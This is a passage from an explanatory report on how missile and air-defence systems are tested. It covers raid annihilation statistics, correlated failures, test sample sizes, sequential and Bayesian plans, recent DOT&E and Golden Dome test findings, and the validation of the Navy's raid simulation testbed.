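The requirement should account for equipment failure from the start. Farris and Stuckey remove one weapon at a time to see how much it contributes, and consider how often each is likely to be available. Suppose a defence stops 90% of raids with both radars working and 50% with only one. If one radar is out of action a tenth of the time, the defence stops 86% of raids overall, but a crew sailing with a broken radar needs to know the 50% figure.

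### Ten threats at 95% each

Suppose a defence stops each threat in a ten-threat raid with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of stopping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the defence stops either all ten or none, it is 0.95. The expected number of threats that get through is 0.5 in both cases, because it is the sum of the ten individual probabilities of 0.05, however the outcomes are linked.

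| How the outcomes are linked | Probability of no leakers | Expected leakers | Probability that all ten leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one leaker | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.5 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Shared fault in 3% of raids, otherwise independent | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| All succeed or fail together | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Raid annihilation can therefore be less likely than it would be if the outcomes for each threat were independent. The defence uses the same interceptors against every threat, and stopping one can make it harder to stop another, which moves the result towards the top row. The bottom row has the best raid score but also the worst disasters. In the Australian defence study *The Theoretical Layered Air-Defence Capability of a Ship*, Bradford expresses results as the probability of defeating every threat or as the expected number of hits. A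 test report should give both, along with the full spread of outcomes if there are enough raids to show it.

The table doesn't mean that shared faults are good for a defence. It holds the single-threat rate at 0.95 throughout, whereas adding a shared fault to a real system lowers that rate. It also puts a ceiling on what more interceptors can achieve. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, writes the probability of stopping one target as

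$$K = P_{\text{track}}\,[1-(1-k)^n]$$

where $P_{\text{track}}$ is the probability that nothing common to all the shots goes wrong (such as a failure to track the target), $k$ is the chance that one shot succeeds, and $n$ is the number of shots. With $P_{\text{track}}$ at 0.95 and $k$ at 0.8, one shot gives 0.76, two give 0.91 and three give 0.94. No number of shots gives more than 0.95. If tracking fails independently for each threat, the defence can't stop more than about 60% of ten-threat raids, however many interceptors it has. If one fault blinds it to the whole raid, the ceiling is 95%.

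Backup systems have the same weakness. If two protections each fail independently once in 100 times, both fail together once in 10,000. A shared cause that disables both once in 1,000 times raises that rate to about 11 in 10,000. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from underground particle-physics experiments, makes the general point that a small common cause can dominate the total failure rate. A tester who has shown that each protection is good will therefore usually learn more by looking for a shared clock, power supply or software library than by measuring each protection more precisely.

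A fault common to every unit can go undetected through many successful tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes an intercept test of the US homeland missile defence that reportedly failed because of a battery problem. Every interceptor of both types then in use apparently had the same problem, but it had not appeared in earlier, less stressful tests.

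The wording of a requirement can also make a raid score sound better than it is. Wilkening cites a US criterion of 95% confidence in destroying 95% of an attack. He reads this as a 0.95 probability that no more than one of 20 warheads gets through, and calculates that the probability of stopping all 20 is only 0.67. (Solving the equation without rounding gives about 0.70.) The gap between that figure and 95% matters a great deal when the warheads are nuclear.

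### How many raids are enough?

If a defence stops a raid with probability 0.90, it will stop 29 independent raids in a row with probability 0.90²⁹, or 4.7%. That result would be surprising if the true rate were 0.90 or lower, so testers say it supports a rate of at least 0.90 at 95% confidence. For 0.99, they need 299 raids without a failure. For a required rate $r$, they need the smallest $n$ for which $r^n$ is no more than 0.05. The 95% confidence means that a defence below the required rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular defence has a 95% probability of being good enough.

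The 29-raid plan is also harsh on good systems. A defence with a true success rate of 0.95, comfortably above the requirement, would get through all 29 raids only 23% of the time. Statisticians call the chance of passing a system that deserves to pass the power of the test. Allowing a failure or two raises it, at the cost of more raids:

| Plan | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.90 | If 0.95 | If 0.99 |
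|---|---|---|---|
| 29 raids, no failures | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 raids, at most one failure | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 raids, at most two failures | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

A programme that wants a short test must therefore either build a defence that performs much better than required or accept a high risk of failing. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires test plans to state the sample size and, where appropriate, the power and confidence. DOT&E's *Best Practices and Statistical Measures of Merit for Assessing Test Designs* (2013) says there is "no one-size-fits-all solution" for judging a design, but still treats power and confidence as the main tools.

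Twenty-nine raids of ten threats need 290 targets. Testing against one target at a time would take almost as many, even if outcomes were independent. To stop 90% of ten-threat raids, a defence would have to stop each threat with probability 0.9895, and showing that takes 285 single-target trials without a failure. Nobody fires on this scale at sea. According to DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise*, the US Navy instead gets its statistical confidence from simulated raids, after checking the simulation against a few live firings.

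### Why ten threats are not ten trials

Threats in the same raid meet the same radar, software, crew and weather, so their outcomes may not be independent. This affects how much a test shows. If a defence stops every threat in three raids of ten, 30 independent successes would support a single-threat success rate of at least about 0.90 at 95% confidence. But if the threats in each raid are always stopped or missed together, the test contains only three trials, which support a rate of at least 0.37.

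The effective number of independent trials usually lies between the number of raids and the number of intercepts. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of observations by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With ten threats per raid and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 30 intercepts carry about as much information as eight independent ones. When nothing has failed, however, testers can't estimate the correlation from the data. They have to justify a value from the design or from earlier failures, and the safe course is to count each raid as a single trial.

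The results of separate raids can be linked too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why software failures cluster: one failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or the inputs may drift into a region the program handles badly and stay there. Restarting the system between raids removes the first cause, but it also prevents testers from finding faults that build up over a long watch. A sensible test includes some raids after a restart and some after many hours of running, and records which is which.

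Salako and Zhao also found that, in some scenarios, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long run without failures can come from a reliable system, but it can also come from strongly linked outcomes. A few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters.

### Zero wrongful engagements

If a defence makes no wrongful engagement in $n$ independent passes by friendly aircraft, the 95% upper limit on $p$, its chance of a wrongful engagement per pass, is about $3/n$. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects nobody has yet seen, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples over 30. The arithmetic is the same as for the 29 raids, since $(1-p)^n$ falls to 0.05 when $np$ is about 3. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$.

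A trial of 300 passes with no wrongful engagements shows only that the rate of wrongful engagement is probably below 1%. Near an airport with 400 flights a day, a 1% rate would mean four wrongful engagements daily. Supporting a rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 passes without a wrongful engagement, far more than any live trial can provide. Testers can instead feed recorded air traffic through the software, but recorded aircraft can't react to warnings or change course in response, so recordings test identification better than they test the whole encounter.

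Another question in the medical paper is how thoroughly anyone looked for the event. Weapons are usually disabled when friendly aircraft fly past in a test, so a count of launches would be zero whatever the software did. Testers have to log engagement orders and recommendations instead.

Even a low error rate can produce mostly wrong labels when few of the objects in view are hostile. Suppose an identification program labels 95% of hostile tracks hostile, and mislabels 2% of friendly ones:

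| | During an attack | On a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 10 | 1 |
| Friendly tracks | 40 | 400 |
| Hostile tracks labelled hostile | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Friendly tracks labelled hostile | 0.8 | 8 |
| Share of hostile labels that are right | 92% | 11% |

The software is the same in both columns. In a test that uses mostly hostile targets, as most live firings do, 92% of hostile labels could be right, but a crew that trusted hostile labels on a quiet day because of this figure would be wrong about eight times in nine. Test reports should therefore give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with the share of hostile labels expected to be correct in each place and alert state in which the defence will operate.

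Getting back to 92% on the quiet day would require cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.02%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 15,000 friendly tracks with no errors. Restricting the automatic mode to times when an attack is likely is much easier than improving identification a hundredfold, but someone then has to judge correctly when an attack is likely.

### Spreading a few trials over many conditions

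All these sample sizes assume that the raids represent the conditions in which the defence will fight. An average can hide a condition in which the defence performs badly. If a defence always succeeds in seven equally common conditions and succeeds 30% of the time in an eighth, its overall rate is 91%, enough to meet a 90% requirement. McGinnity and Freeman (2015), in *Statistical Design and Validation of Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Tools*, warn against averaging over conditions for this reason.

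Five factors with three settings each make 243 combinations, so giving each combination its own 29 raids would take over 7,000 raids, which is impractical. Designed experiments instead vary several factors at once, so that every trial provides information about all of them. Suppose testers have 16 raids and want to know the effects of sea clutter, missile speed and the loss of a radar. If they change one factor at a time from a baseline, they can estimate each effect only by comparing four raids with four. Running all eight combinations twice lets them compare eight raids with eight for each effect. They can also see whether two factors together are worse than the sum of their separate effects.

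When even eight combinations are too many, testers can run a carefully chosen half:

| Sea clutter | Missile speed | Radars working |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | One |
| Low | Fast | Two |
| High | Slow | Two |
| High | Fast | One |

Each setting appears twice, and every pair of settings from different factors appears once. But the results can be ambiguous. If fast missiles in heavy clutter are unusually hard to stop, the last raid will go badly, and the loss of a radar will appear to be the cause. Such combinations are common in raid defence, so half-designs suit early screening, when the aim is to find out which factors matter. McGinnity and Freeman recommend response-surface designs for fitting curves and optimal designs where safety rules forbid some combinations.

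A submarine sonar test shows how much good design can add. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Test and Evaluation*, a decade of trials at sea had never shown a statistically significant improvement from any software update, partly because no trial used two versions under the same conditions. The institute, which advises the Pentagon, designed a 120-run laboratory test in which operators searched recordings of real encounters using the old or the new version. The design varied the type of submarine, its noise and the sonar array, and included recordings with no submarine to measure false alarms. The new version cut the median detection time by 46%. Some combinations of conditions had few runs, in one case only three, but a statistical model used all the runs with a submarine present to estimate the detection time for each combination.

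The sonar test also measured time, which gives more information than a pass or fail. Under pass/fail scoring, a defence that stops a missile with half a second to spare counts the same as one that stops it with 20 seconds left. Recording the time left can expose conditions where the defence is weak before a threat gets through. But the statistical model is still an assumption, and it can't reveal a sudden failure at a combination of conditions that nobody tested. Deliberate searches in simulation are better suited to finding such failures.

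Testers do not always control the conditions. In an operational test of an Army radar that tracks incoming shells, soldiers chose the operating mode and used some modes much more than others. The institute used regression to separate the effects of mode, projectile and geometry across 323 firings. Letting soldiers choose made the test more realistic but provided weaker evidence about the modes they used less.

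### Fixed and sequential plans

Testers can set the number of raids in advance, or they can use a sequential plan, in which they check the evidence after each raid and stop when it is strong enough to pass or fail the defence. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) includes sequential analysis among its topics.

The standard version compares two possible success rates, say an unacceptable 0.90 and a good 0.99. Testers keep a running score that starts at 1. Each defeated raid multiplies the score by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. Testers accept the defence if the score reaches 19 and reject it if the score falls to 1/19, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%. With no failures, they accept after 31 raids. With one failure, they accept after 57. Two failures in the first 19 raids lead to rejection. The plan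 needs roughly 25 raids on average if the true rate is 0.90 and 40 if it is 0.99. A fixed plan that separates the two rates about as well needs 61.

Sequential testing saves the most raids when the system is bad, which is when a programme most wants to stop using up targets. But testers have to set the stopping rule before the first raid. Suppose they plan 29 raids with no failures allowed, see one failure, and extend the test to 46 raids with one allowed. After another failure, they extend it to 61 with two allowed. A defence that succeeds in 90% of raids would pass any one of these plans less than 5% of the time, but it would pass 9% of the time if testers kept extending the test this way. Live programmes also have to book ranges and targets long ahead, so they can rarely stop after any given raid. Sequential plans are better suited to simulation, laboratory tests, and live trials in which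 testers review the results after each block of firings.

### Bayesian plans and old data

A Bayesian plan starts with a belief about the success rate and updates it with each result. This lets testers use engineering evidence and earlier trials, but the answer depends on the starting belief. Salako and Zhao describe a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs and the method finds the least favourable starting belief consistent with them.

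Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the defence fails in at most 1% of raids, and the requirement allows 10%. In the worst case, the rest of the belief sits just above 10%. After $n$ independent raids with no failures, the probability that the defence meets the requirement is at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(0.99)^n}{\theta\,(0.99)^n+(1-\theta)(0.90)^n}$$

To reach 95%, an assessor who starts at $\theta$ = 0.8 needs 17 raids, one who starts at 0.5 needs 31, and a sceptic who starts at 0.1 needs 54. The reduction from the fixed plan's 29 raids therefore comes entirely from the starting belief, and it is worth having only if an assessor independent of the contractor can defend that belief with evidence. A Bayesian answer can also be closer to what a commander wants to know. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako,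 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will complete a period of future operation without failing.

Testers are most tempted to take their starting beliefs from earlier tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses makes a good case for doing so in its analysis of the Army's Stryker armoured vehicle. One variant failed only once in its operational test, and that test alone implied 8,494 miles between failures. No vehicle of that variant had driven more than 2,000 miles, and earlier tests had suggested less than 2,200 miles between failures. The institute combined data from both test phases and all the variants in one model, which assumed that reliability fell by the same factor for every variant when soldiers took over. That assumption was reasonable because the variants shared a chassis and nobody had made major changes between the phases.

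An update to a tracking program can break that assumption without any visible sign. Suppose the old version defeated all 40 of its test raids and the new version has defeated all 10 of its own. Pooling the results gives 50 successes and a lower limit of 0.94 at 95% confidence. The new version's results alone give a lower limit of only 0.74. If the update introduced a fault in how the software handles crossing tracks, the 40 old raids contain no information about it.

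It helps to treat the possible fault separately. If engineers think there is a 20% chance that the update has cut the success rate from 0.98 to 0.80, ten successes with the new version reduce that chance to about 3%. Another 400 successes with the old version would leave it at 20%. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long used the records of older systems to assess new mechanical ones, but that software makes this harder. They offer a conservative Bayesian method for cases where people believe the replacement is better. The method can discount a doubtful belief, but engineers still need evidence that the replacement is at least as good.

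Under the Pentagon's 2024 manual, a risk assessment for each programme determines how much earlier test evidence it can reuse. The assessment considers the system's complexity, how closely earlier tests resembled operations, and how much a failure would matter. For a raid defence, it should also consider which code changed and what depends on it. If only a display font has changed, the programme may be justified in keeping nearly all the old evidence. A change to the rule that matches detections to tracks affects identification, assignment and every engagement order, so testers should restart the raid and wrongful-engagement counts from zero and use the old results mainly to choose which conditions to test first.

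## What live firing trials can and cannot show

Testers can use live or simulated raids, and live firings come closest to a real attack. An interceptor has to reach a physical object through real weather, and the system has to cope with sensor noise, late messages and wiring faults that nobody thought to simulate. But live firings are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so programmes first run cheaper tests that each leave out part of the engagement.

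### From components to raids

Component trials usually come first, such as firing a rocket motor on a stand or pointing a radar at a reflector of known size. Success at this stage can come years before a working weapon. Collins (2026), the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the Next Generation Interceptor, a planned addition to the missiles that defend the US homeland, would have its second-stage motor fired on a stand that month. The agency plans to fly two of its kill vehicles (the parts that collide with the target) in 2028 and whole interceptors in 2029, with delivery in 2030. Until the whole interceptor flies, engineers can't be sure, for example, that vibration from the motor won't disrupt the sensor above it.

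In a tracking test, a real target flies but no interceptor is launched. In June 2025 the agency's new long-range radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and reported it to the command network, and the homeland defence system simulated an intercept. These tests give the tracking software real radar returns without using up an interceptor. They can also use other organisations' launches, as the agency did with two Air Force missile tests that year. However, a simulated interceptor flies exactly as its model predicts, never launches late, and leaves no debris for the radar to sort out.

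In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real equipment or its real software responds to simulated inputs. Testers can present a whole raid, disable a radar halfway through, and run the same raid again after a repair. In February 2025 the agency used such a test to check updates that addressed problems found the year before. The main weakness is that every threat comes from a model, so the equipment may perform well against simulated missiles that don't behave like real ones. The simulation also has to run in real time, which DOT&E reports the agency has sometimes struggled to achieve with its increasingly complex models. If a simulated radar report arrives half a second late because a computer was busy, the tracker may create a duplicate that wouldn't occur in the field, and engineers may spend weeks fixing the wrong thing. A rehearsal before the latest series exposed many integration problems early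 enough to keep them out of the formal tests.

The first live intercept normally involves a single target. In December 2024 a land-based version of Aegis, the US Navy's main air and missile defence system, used a new radar on Guam to track a medium-range ballistic missile target and hit it with an interceptor. The test showed that the radar, software and interceptor could complete an engagement together, which no earlier stage could show. But the system had no other targets to track or intercept, and its radar had only one face, so it covered only part of the sky.

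Collins says the agency plans to field an interim capability on Guam by 2027 "based on a successful 2024 intercept test". On its own, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. The agency also has ground tests and years of experience with Aegis elsewhere, so the plan is less rash than that figure suggests. But the intercept is very weak evidence that the island can withstand a raid. DOT&E judges that the system needs further development and testing before it can work with the Army and Navy equipment around it.

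The last step is to fire at several targets at once with operational crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Most Complex Missile Defense Test Ever* describes an October 2012 test in which soldiers, sailors and airmen in the western Pacific used Patriot, THAAD and Aegis against three ballistic and two cruise missile targets simultaneously. A test like this can expose faults in how separate systems share tracks and divide the work. Each system had fewer than two targets on average, though, so the test put less strain on any one system's radar and interceptors. In May 2025, NATO forces held a series of live firings, mainly to build joint command and control, in which two Aegis destroyers engaged ballistic missile targets.

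The setting remains artificial even at this stage. In *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), the transcript of an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano calls a flight test campaign planned for 2026 a "graduation opportunity" for the Guam defence. The Army chose White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico for the campaign, and most of the equipment is due to move to Guam in 2027 and 2028. A desert range has no sea clutter, so the system will still face some of Guam's conditions for the first time after the campaign.

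Testers can enlarge a small live raid by inserting virtual threats into the live system. This is a sensible way to put more load on the assignment software and the crew. If the virtual threats enter as finished tracks, however, they bypass the radar and the tracker, where many raid faults begin. Testers should report how many threats were real and where the virtual ones entered the system.

### The Self-Defense Test Ship

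Testing a ship's short-range defences is dangerous even when they work. If a gun breaks up a supersonic missile one kilometre away, the fragments may still be travelling at around 900 metres per second and could reach the ship in little more than a second. According to a 2015 account, safety rules let crewed ships test their short-range defences against only one of six categories of cruise missile.

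The Navy's solution is the Self-Defense Test Ship, a remotely controlled destroyer. Because nobody is aboard, targets can come much closer, and the ship's guns and short-range missiles can fire at the distances combat would require.

Removing the crew, who are part of the system under test, means the trial cannot show whether they would misread a display, hesitate, or switch off the automatic mode after a false alarm. Trials on crewed ships can test this, but only against slower or more distant targets. The Navy therefore has no live test of how a crew and an automated defence behave together in the last 20 seconds of a supersonic attack, and has to infer it from separate trials and simulators.

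According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Navy has traditionally used the ship to evaluate close-in self-defence and will need a replacement to test the modernised Aegis and the Integrated Combat System. DOT&E therefore sides with the Navy's operational testers in their dispute with acquisition officials.

### What the independent test office has found

DOT&E's latest annual findings on missile defence, which appeared in March 2026 and cover fiscal year 2025, credit the existing systems with a good deal:

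| Defence | What it has demonstrated | Limit or gap |
|---|---|---|
| US homeland interceptors | Defence against a small number of missiles with ranges over 3,000 km | Only simple decoys or similar devices on the attacking missiles; needs the full sensor network |
| Regional defences together | Defence against a small number of medium- or intermediate-range missiles, and representative raids of short-range ones | Ranges below 4,000 km |
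| Aegis, in space | Intercepts of several kinds of ballistic missile, including some with complex separating parts | Tests have not covered all expected threat types, features and raid sizes |
| Aegis, final phase of flight | Intercepts of ballistic missiles; simulated engagements of some hypersonic ones | A live hypersonic intercept is still to come |
| THAAD | Intercepts of short- to intermediate-range missiles, inside and outside the atmosphere | More complex engagements and raids |
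| Patriot | Defence of a single site against missiles and aircraft | Operational testing of the next software build was due to begin in fiscal year 2026 |

"Demonstrated" here means the defence was able to do something under the stated conditions. The term doesn't imply a success rate, and the public findings don't include a probability of raid annihilation for any of these systems. DOT&E provides further information in a classified report.

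DOT&E's main criticism is that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all covered too narrow a range of realistic conditions, including raid size, jamming, debris from earlier intercepts, engagements by several systems at once, and the decoys and other devices that attacking missiles may carry. It has also reported since fiscal year 2022 that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability, at the expense of operational realism.

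There is a reasonable case for the agency's approach. If a new radar, a new interceptor and a complicated raid are all tried for the first time in one test and the test fails, engineers may not be able to tell why. A simple demonstration is easier to learn from and less likely to waste an expensive target. But when the programme moves on to the next new capability without retesting the last one under harder conditions, it accumulates successes that each apply to one favourable case. DOT&E wants realistic intercept tests partly because they show how systems affect each other and supply the referent data needed to check simulations.

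The year's test record supports the criticism. DOT&E lists 22 events in fiscal year 2025, including cyber tests and computer runs. Only three involved firing interceptors at targets: the Guam test, the NATO exercises, and a developmental test in which Patriot shot down a manoeuvring target that carried jamming equipment. None of the three required a test plan approved by DOT&E, and the office observed only the one on Guam. This was not improper, since developmental tests and exercises serve other purposes, but very little of the year's live-fire evidence came from tests that an independent office helped shape.

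Better targets would make live trials more informative. The Navy's supersonic target still needs to be able to fly evasive manoeuvres and steep dives like those of some anti-ship missiles, and its subsonic target needs more advanced jamming equipment. A defence that does well against many targets flying straight could still have a tracker that lags badly in a turn. DOT&E recommends "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary methodically. These would suit the designed experiments in the previous section and depend less on perfectly copying one foreign missile. Adversaries develop threats faster than the agency develops targets, so testers who wait for perfect copies will always be testing against old threats.

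In December 2024 DOT&E rejected version 26.1 of the agency's master test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. One major reason was that two ships that collect data on missile flights are nearing the end of their lives. Congress has since provided $530 million, enough to replace one ship and pay for part of the other's replacement. The agency expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal years 2030 and 2031.

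The agency has started to rewrite its whole approach to testing. Collins describes a plan to test at least once a quarter and to combine flight, ground and cyber testing. More frequent tests should catch software faults sooner after each update, but they also need more targets, range time and data collection, which the rejected plan was short of. Without these, most of the extra tests will probably be ground tests or tracking exercises, and the shortage of realistic raids will remain.

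### Golden Dome's exercises

SIGNAL Media's *Golden Dome for America Invites Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that the Golden Dome programme completed two live-fire exercises in the eight months to late August 2026. Officials deliberately did not discuss them until afterwards. One took place at White Sands in June. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, had given the Missile Defense Agency the task in January. According to Defense Daily, he said the test put more threats in the air than any other in the range's history and met every objective he had set the agency.

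Officials have made two different claims about what the exercises showed. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, says the team designed them to validate software and new "sensor-to-shooter linkages", which let one unit's sensor direct another's weapon (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Guetlein concludes more broadly that the sensors, weapons and command network will be "effective against the threats as they are currently designed" (Aerospace America, *Guetlein Golden Dome has first operational site and completed two tests*, 2026).

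Gibson's claim is easier to accept than Guetlein's. A few firings can show that a message reaches the right launcher in time, although even a working link may fail under a heavier load. Guetlein's claim would need results from many raids under varied conditions, and he did not identify the equipment tested. He also called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what the programme must do for 2028. Gibson said the programme wants to "learn where failure is", but a test that meets every objective does not show where the system fails. The objectives may have been modest because the agency had under six months to prepare. That would justify starting small, but meeting modest objectives would be a poor basis for predicting how the finished shield will perform.

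Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reports that nine companies showed their command-and-control software working in early 2026. Guetlein judged the software "comparable" to what the Army and the Missile Defense Agency already had. Unless we know what measure he used, "comparable" could mean equally fast, equally accurate, or only able to perform the same functions.

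The date of the full integrated test is less certain than some news coverage suggests, because it rests on one unnamed defence official. A CNN story carried by KRDO cites the official as saying that FTI-X, a test of many sensors and weapons working together against multiple targets, was scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2028. Guetlein told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that he aimed to deliver an operational capability by the summer of 2028 and knew what testing would lead there, but neither his testimony nor Collins's statement to the House gives a date for an integrated test.

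The test would come after the capability is due if the official meant the calendar year, or at about the same time, between July and September, if the official meant the US government's fiscal year. Either way, there would be little or no time to fix any problems the test found before the system went into use. The programme plans a larger test in 2027, which could therefore matter more to the decision than FTI-X. However, DefenseScoop reports that further testing depends on funding from Congress for fiscal year 2027.

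### Counter-drone trials

Raids of small drones should be easier to stage than missile raids because the targets are cheaper. Testers could fly ten at once, change one condition, and fly ten more the same afternoon. But the public evidence from recent trials is limited.

In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced what he called the "first milestone test" for Golden Dome. The Debrief quotes his statement that a directed-energy system "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats". Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* describes what appears to be the same event at White Sands and names several of the systems on show. It may also have been the June exercise that Guetlein described. "A multitude" could mean five drones a minute apart or 50 together, so the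 statement doesn't show how hard the test was.

The U.S. Army's *US Army tests laser weapons* describes a trial at Fort Sill in which soldiers had to choose among several threats, follow identification procedures and use laser weapons in varying environmental conditions. This kind of trial is more informative than a staged shoot-down, which can leave out such human decisions. But a description of what soldiers practised does not show how well the defence worked. To judge that, a reader would also need the number and timing of the drones, how many got through, and any orders to engage the wrong object.

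Lasers are also difficult to test. A beam that misses keeps going, so the range has to protect aircraft and people far beyond the target. Damage may build up over several seconds, which makes it harder to tell exactly when a drone stopped being a threat. DOT&E says ranges need laser-specific safety equipment and sensors throughout the engagement zone to record what happens to the target. The Navy also needs accredited stand-ins for drone swarms before it can properly assess lasers on its ships. Keller reports in Marine Corps Times that a directed-energy demonstration is expected in the summer of 2028 as part of the Golden Dome events, which gives the Pentagon some time to fix these problems.

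### How to read an announced success

These questions apply to any announcement that a defence has stopped several threats at once:

- How many targets were there, and how far apart did they arrive? If a defence needs 20 seconds for each drone, ten drones arriving a minute apart amount to ten single-target tests. The announcement should also say how many targets were real and whether they manoeuvred or jammed.
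- What did the crew know beforehand? A crew that expects a missile from the west at ten o'clock has made most of its decision before the radar sees anything. An ordinary crew partway through a long watch is a harder and fairer test than a hand-picked one waiting for the target.
- What else was in the sky? Ranges clear their airspace for safety, so a live firing may offer the system nothing to engage wrongly. Friendly aircraft can fly at a safe distance while testers log the system's recommendations. Even this can be hard to arrange: DOT&E reports that the Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to help test tracking and identification.
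- What was broken? A defence with every radar working, a full stock of interceptors and freshly restarted software is in the best condition it will ever be in. Results with a lost data link or a failed radar deserve their own line in the report.
- Who scored the result, and by what rules? Someone independent of the programme should know the objectives before the firing and decide which attempts count. It is fair to exclude a run because the target failed, but only under a rule written in advance. The number of attempts matters too. A defence that works 70% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 97% of the time, so a programme that announces only its successes will nearly always have one to announce.

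## Showing that a simulation of a raid can be trusted

Live firings give testers only a handful of raids, each flown once in that day's weather. Testers use simulation to estimate the probability of raid annihilation for all other threats and conditions. They do this partly because of cost and safety, but also because no single live venue lets a ship's missiles, decoys and reduced radar signature all work together (McGinnity, 2015). The Navy's requirement allows a ship to defeat a raid with any mixture of the three. The estimate used to decide whether a ship meets that requirement therefore comes largely from simulation, and someone has to show that it is close to what the real ship would achieve.

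### How the models fit together

The US Navy's Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed is a federated simulation. Separate programs, called federates, each model one part of the engagement and exchange messages over a network during the simulated raid. *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach* (Thomas and Dickinson, 2015) describes the version for USS *America*, an amphibious assault ship. That version has a federate for each of the ship's three air-defence radars and two missile systems, another for the command software, and others for the environment and the incoming missiles.

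This arrangement lets specialists model the equipment they know, and nobody has to script how one piece of equipment affects another. For example, if a decoy deceives an incoming missile, the threat federate changes the missile's path, the radar federates report the new positions, the tracker federate updates its track, and the command federate may then reschedule a launch.

By 2015 the testbed was fully digital, and McGinnity reports that many of its system models were the ship's own tactical code running on desktop computers. This removes one source of error, because the simulated ship makes decisions with the same software as the real one. But the code still depends on its inputs, so if the radar federate produces cleaner detections than a real radar would, the code will make better decisions in the simulation than at sea.

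### Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

Thomas and Dickinson report that earlier studies had validated many of the federates separately, but nobody had validated the whole testbed end to end. In a notional example of why this matters, two missiles attack a ship, and each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of stopping its target. If there is time for a second shot after a miss, the ship stops each missile with probability 0.96 and both with probability 0.92. If there is time for only one shot at each, the probability of stopping both is 0.64.

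Suppose the radar federate detects missiles one nautical mile too far out, which gives the simulated ship two extra seconds against a missile covering half a nautical mile per second. Suppose also that the tracker and launcher federates are each one second too fast. With a tolerance of two seconds, each model could pass its own validation. Together, the errors give the simulated ship four seconds that the real ship doesn't have. If that is enough time for a second shot, the simulated ship's chance will be 0.92 when the real ship's is 0.64.

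Errors can also cancel, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose the radar federate detects missiles one nautical mile too far out and the tracker federate is two seconds too slow. The simulation will still get the timing right for a missile that covers a nautical mile in two seconds. Against a missile flying at half that speed, the radar error adds four seconds of warning and the tracker error removes only two, so the simulated ship has two seconds more than it should. Testers would not discover either error from a close match with one live firing of the faster missile.

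Some faults arise from combining federates. The radar federate might include an atmospheric layer that traps radar energy near the sea, while the threat federate, which models the missile's own radar, uses ordinary air. The simulation may give ten targets to a radar model that developers validated with only one. A message may arrive one time step late. Testers can find such faults only by running the models together, and they need live data from whole engagements, the scarcest kind, to know which result is right.

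### The early design: 1,600 simulated raids

The Navy first built the testbed for the *San Antonio* class of amphibious ships. Ortiz (2006), in *A Case Study of T&E Data Supporting A Simulation*, describes these ships as the first US class that had to demonstrate a statistical probability of raid annihilation. At that stage the testbed combined real hardware, real software and digital models at several sites.

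| Level | What varied | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 5 threat types × 2 locations × 2 ship signatures | 20 events |
| Run within an event | 5 times of day × 8 directions of attack × 2 seasons | 80 runs |

The locations were the open Mediterranean and the Strait of Hormuz. The ship had either a "clean" radar signature or a "dirty" one, with its well deck open and a helicopter on deck. Analysts would divide the number of successful runs in each event by 80 to get a probability of success, then average these probabilities by threat, location and signature.

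With one run for each of the 1,600 combinations, the design covered many conditions, but analysts couldn't tell whether a single failure came from the conditions or from chance. They could be more confident about averages. If the simulated ship defeats 90% of raids, 80 runs will usually give a figure within about seven percentage points of that rate, and 1,600 runs within about 1.5 points. These margins account only for chance variation between simulated runs. If the radar federate overstates the radar's range by one nautical mile, the error is present in all 1,600 runs and averaging won't remove it.

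Each run also took two hours. At eight runs per 16-hour day, the full set would take 40 weeks, so the team was trying to automate the runs. None of the planned runs included rain, so even a perfect match with the live tests would provide little evidence of how the ship would perform in heavy rain.

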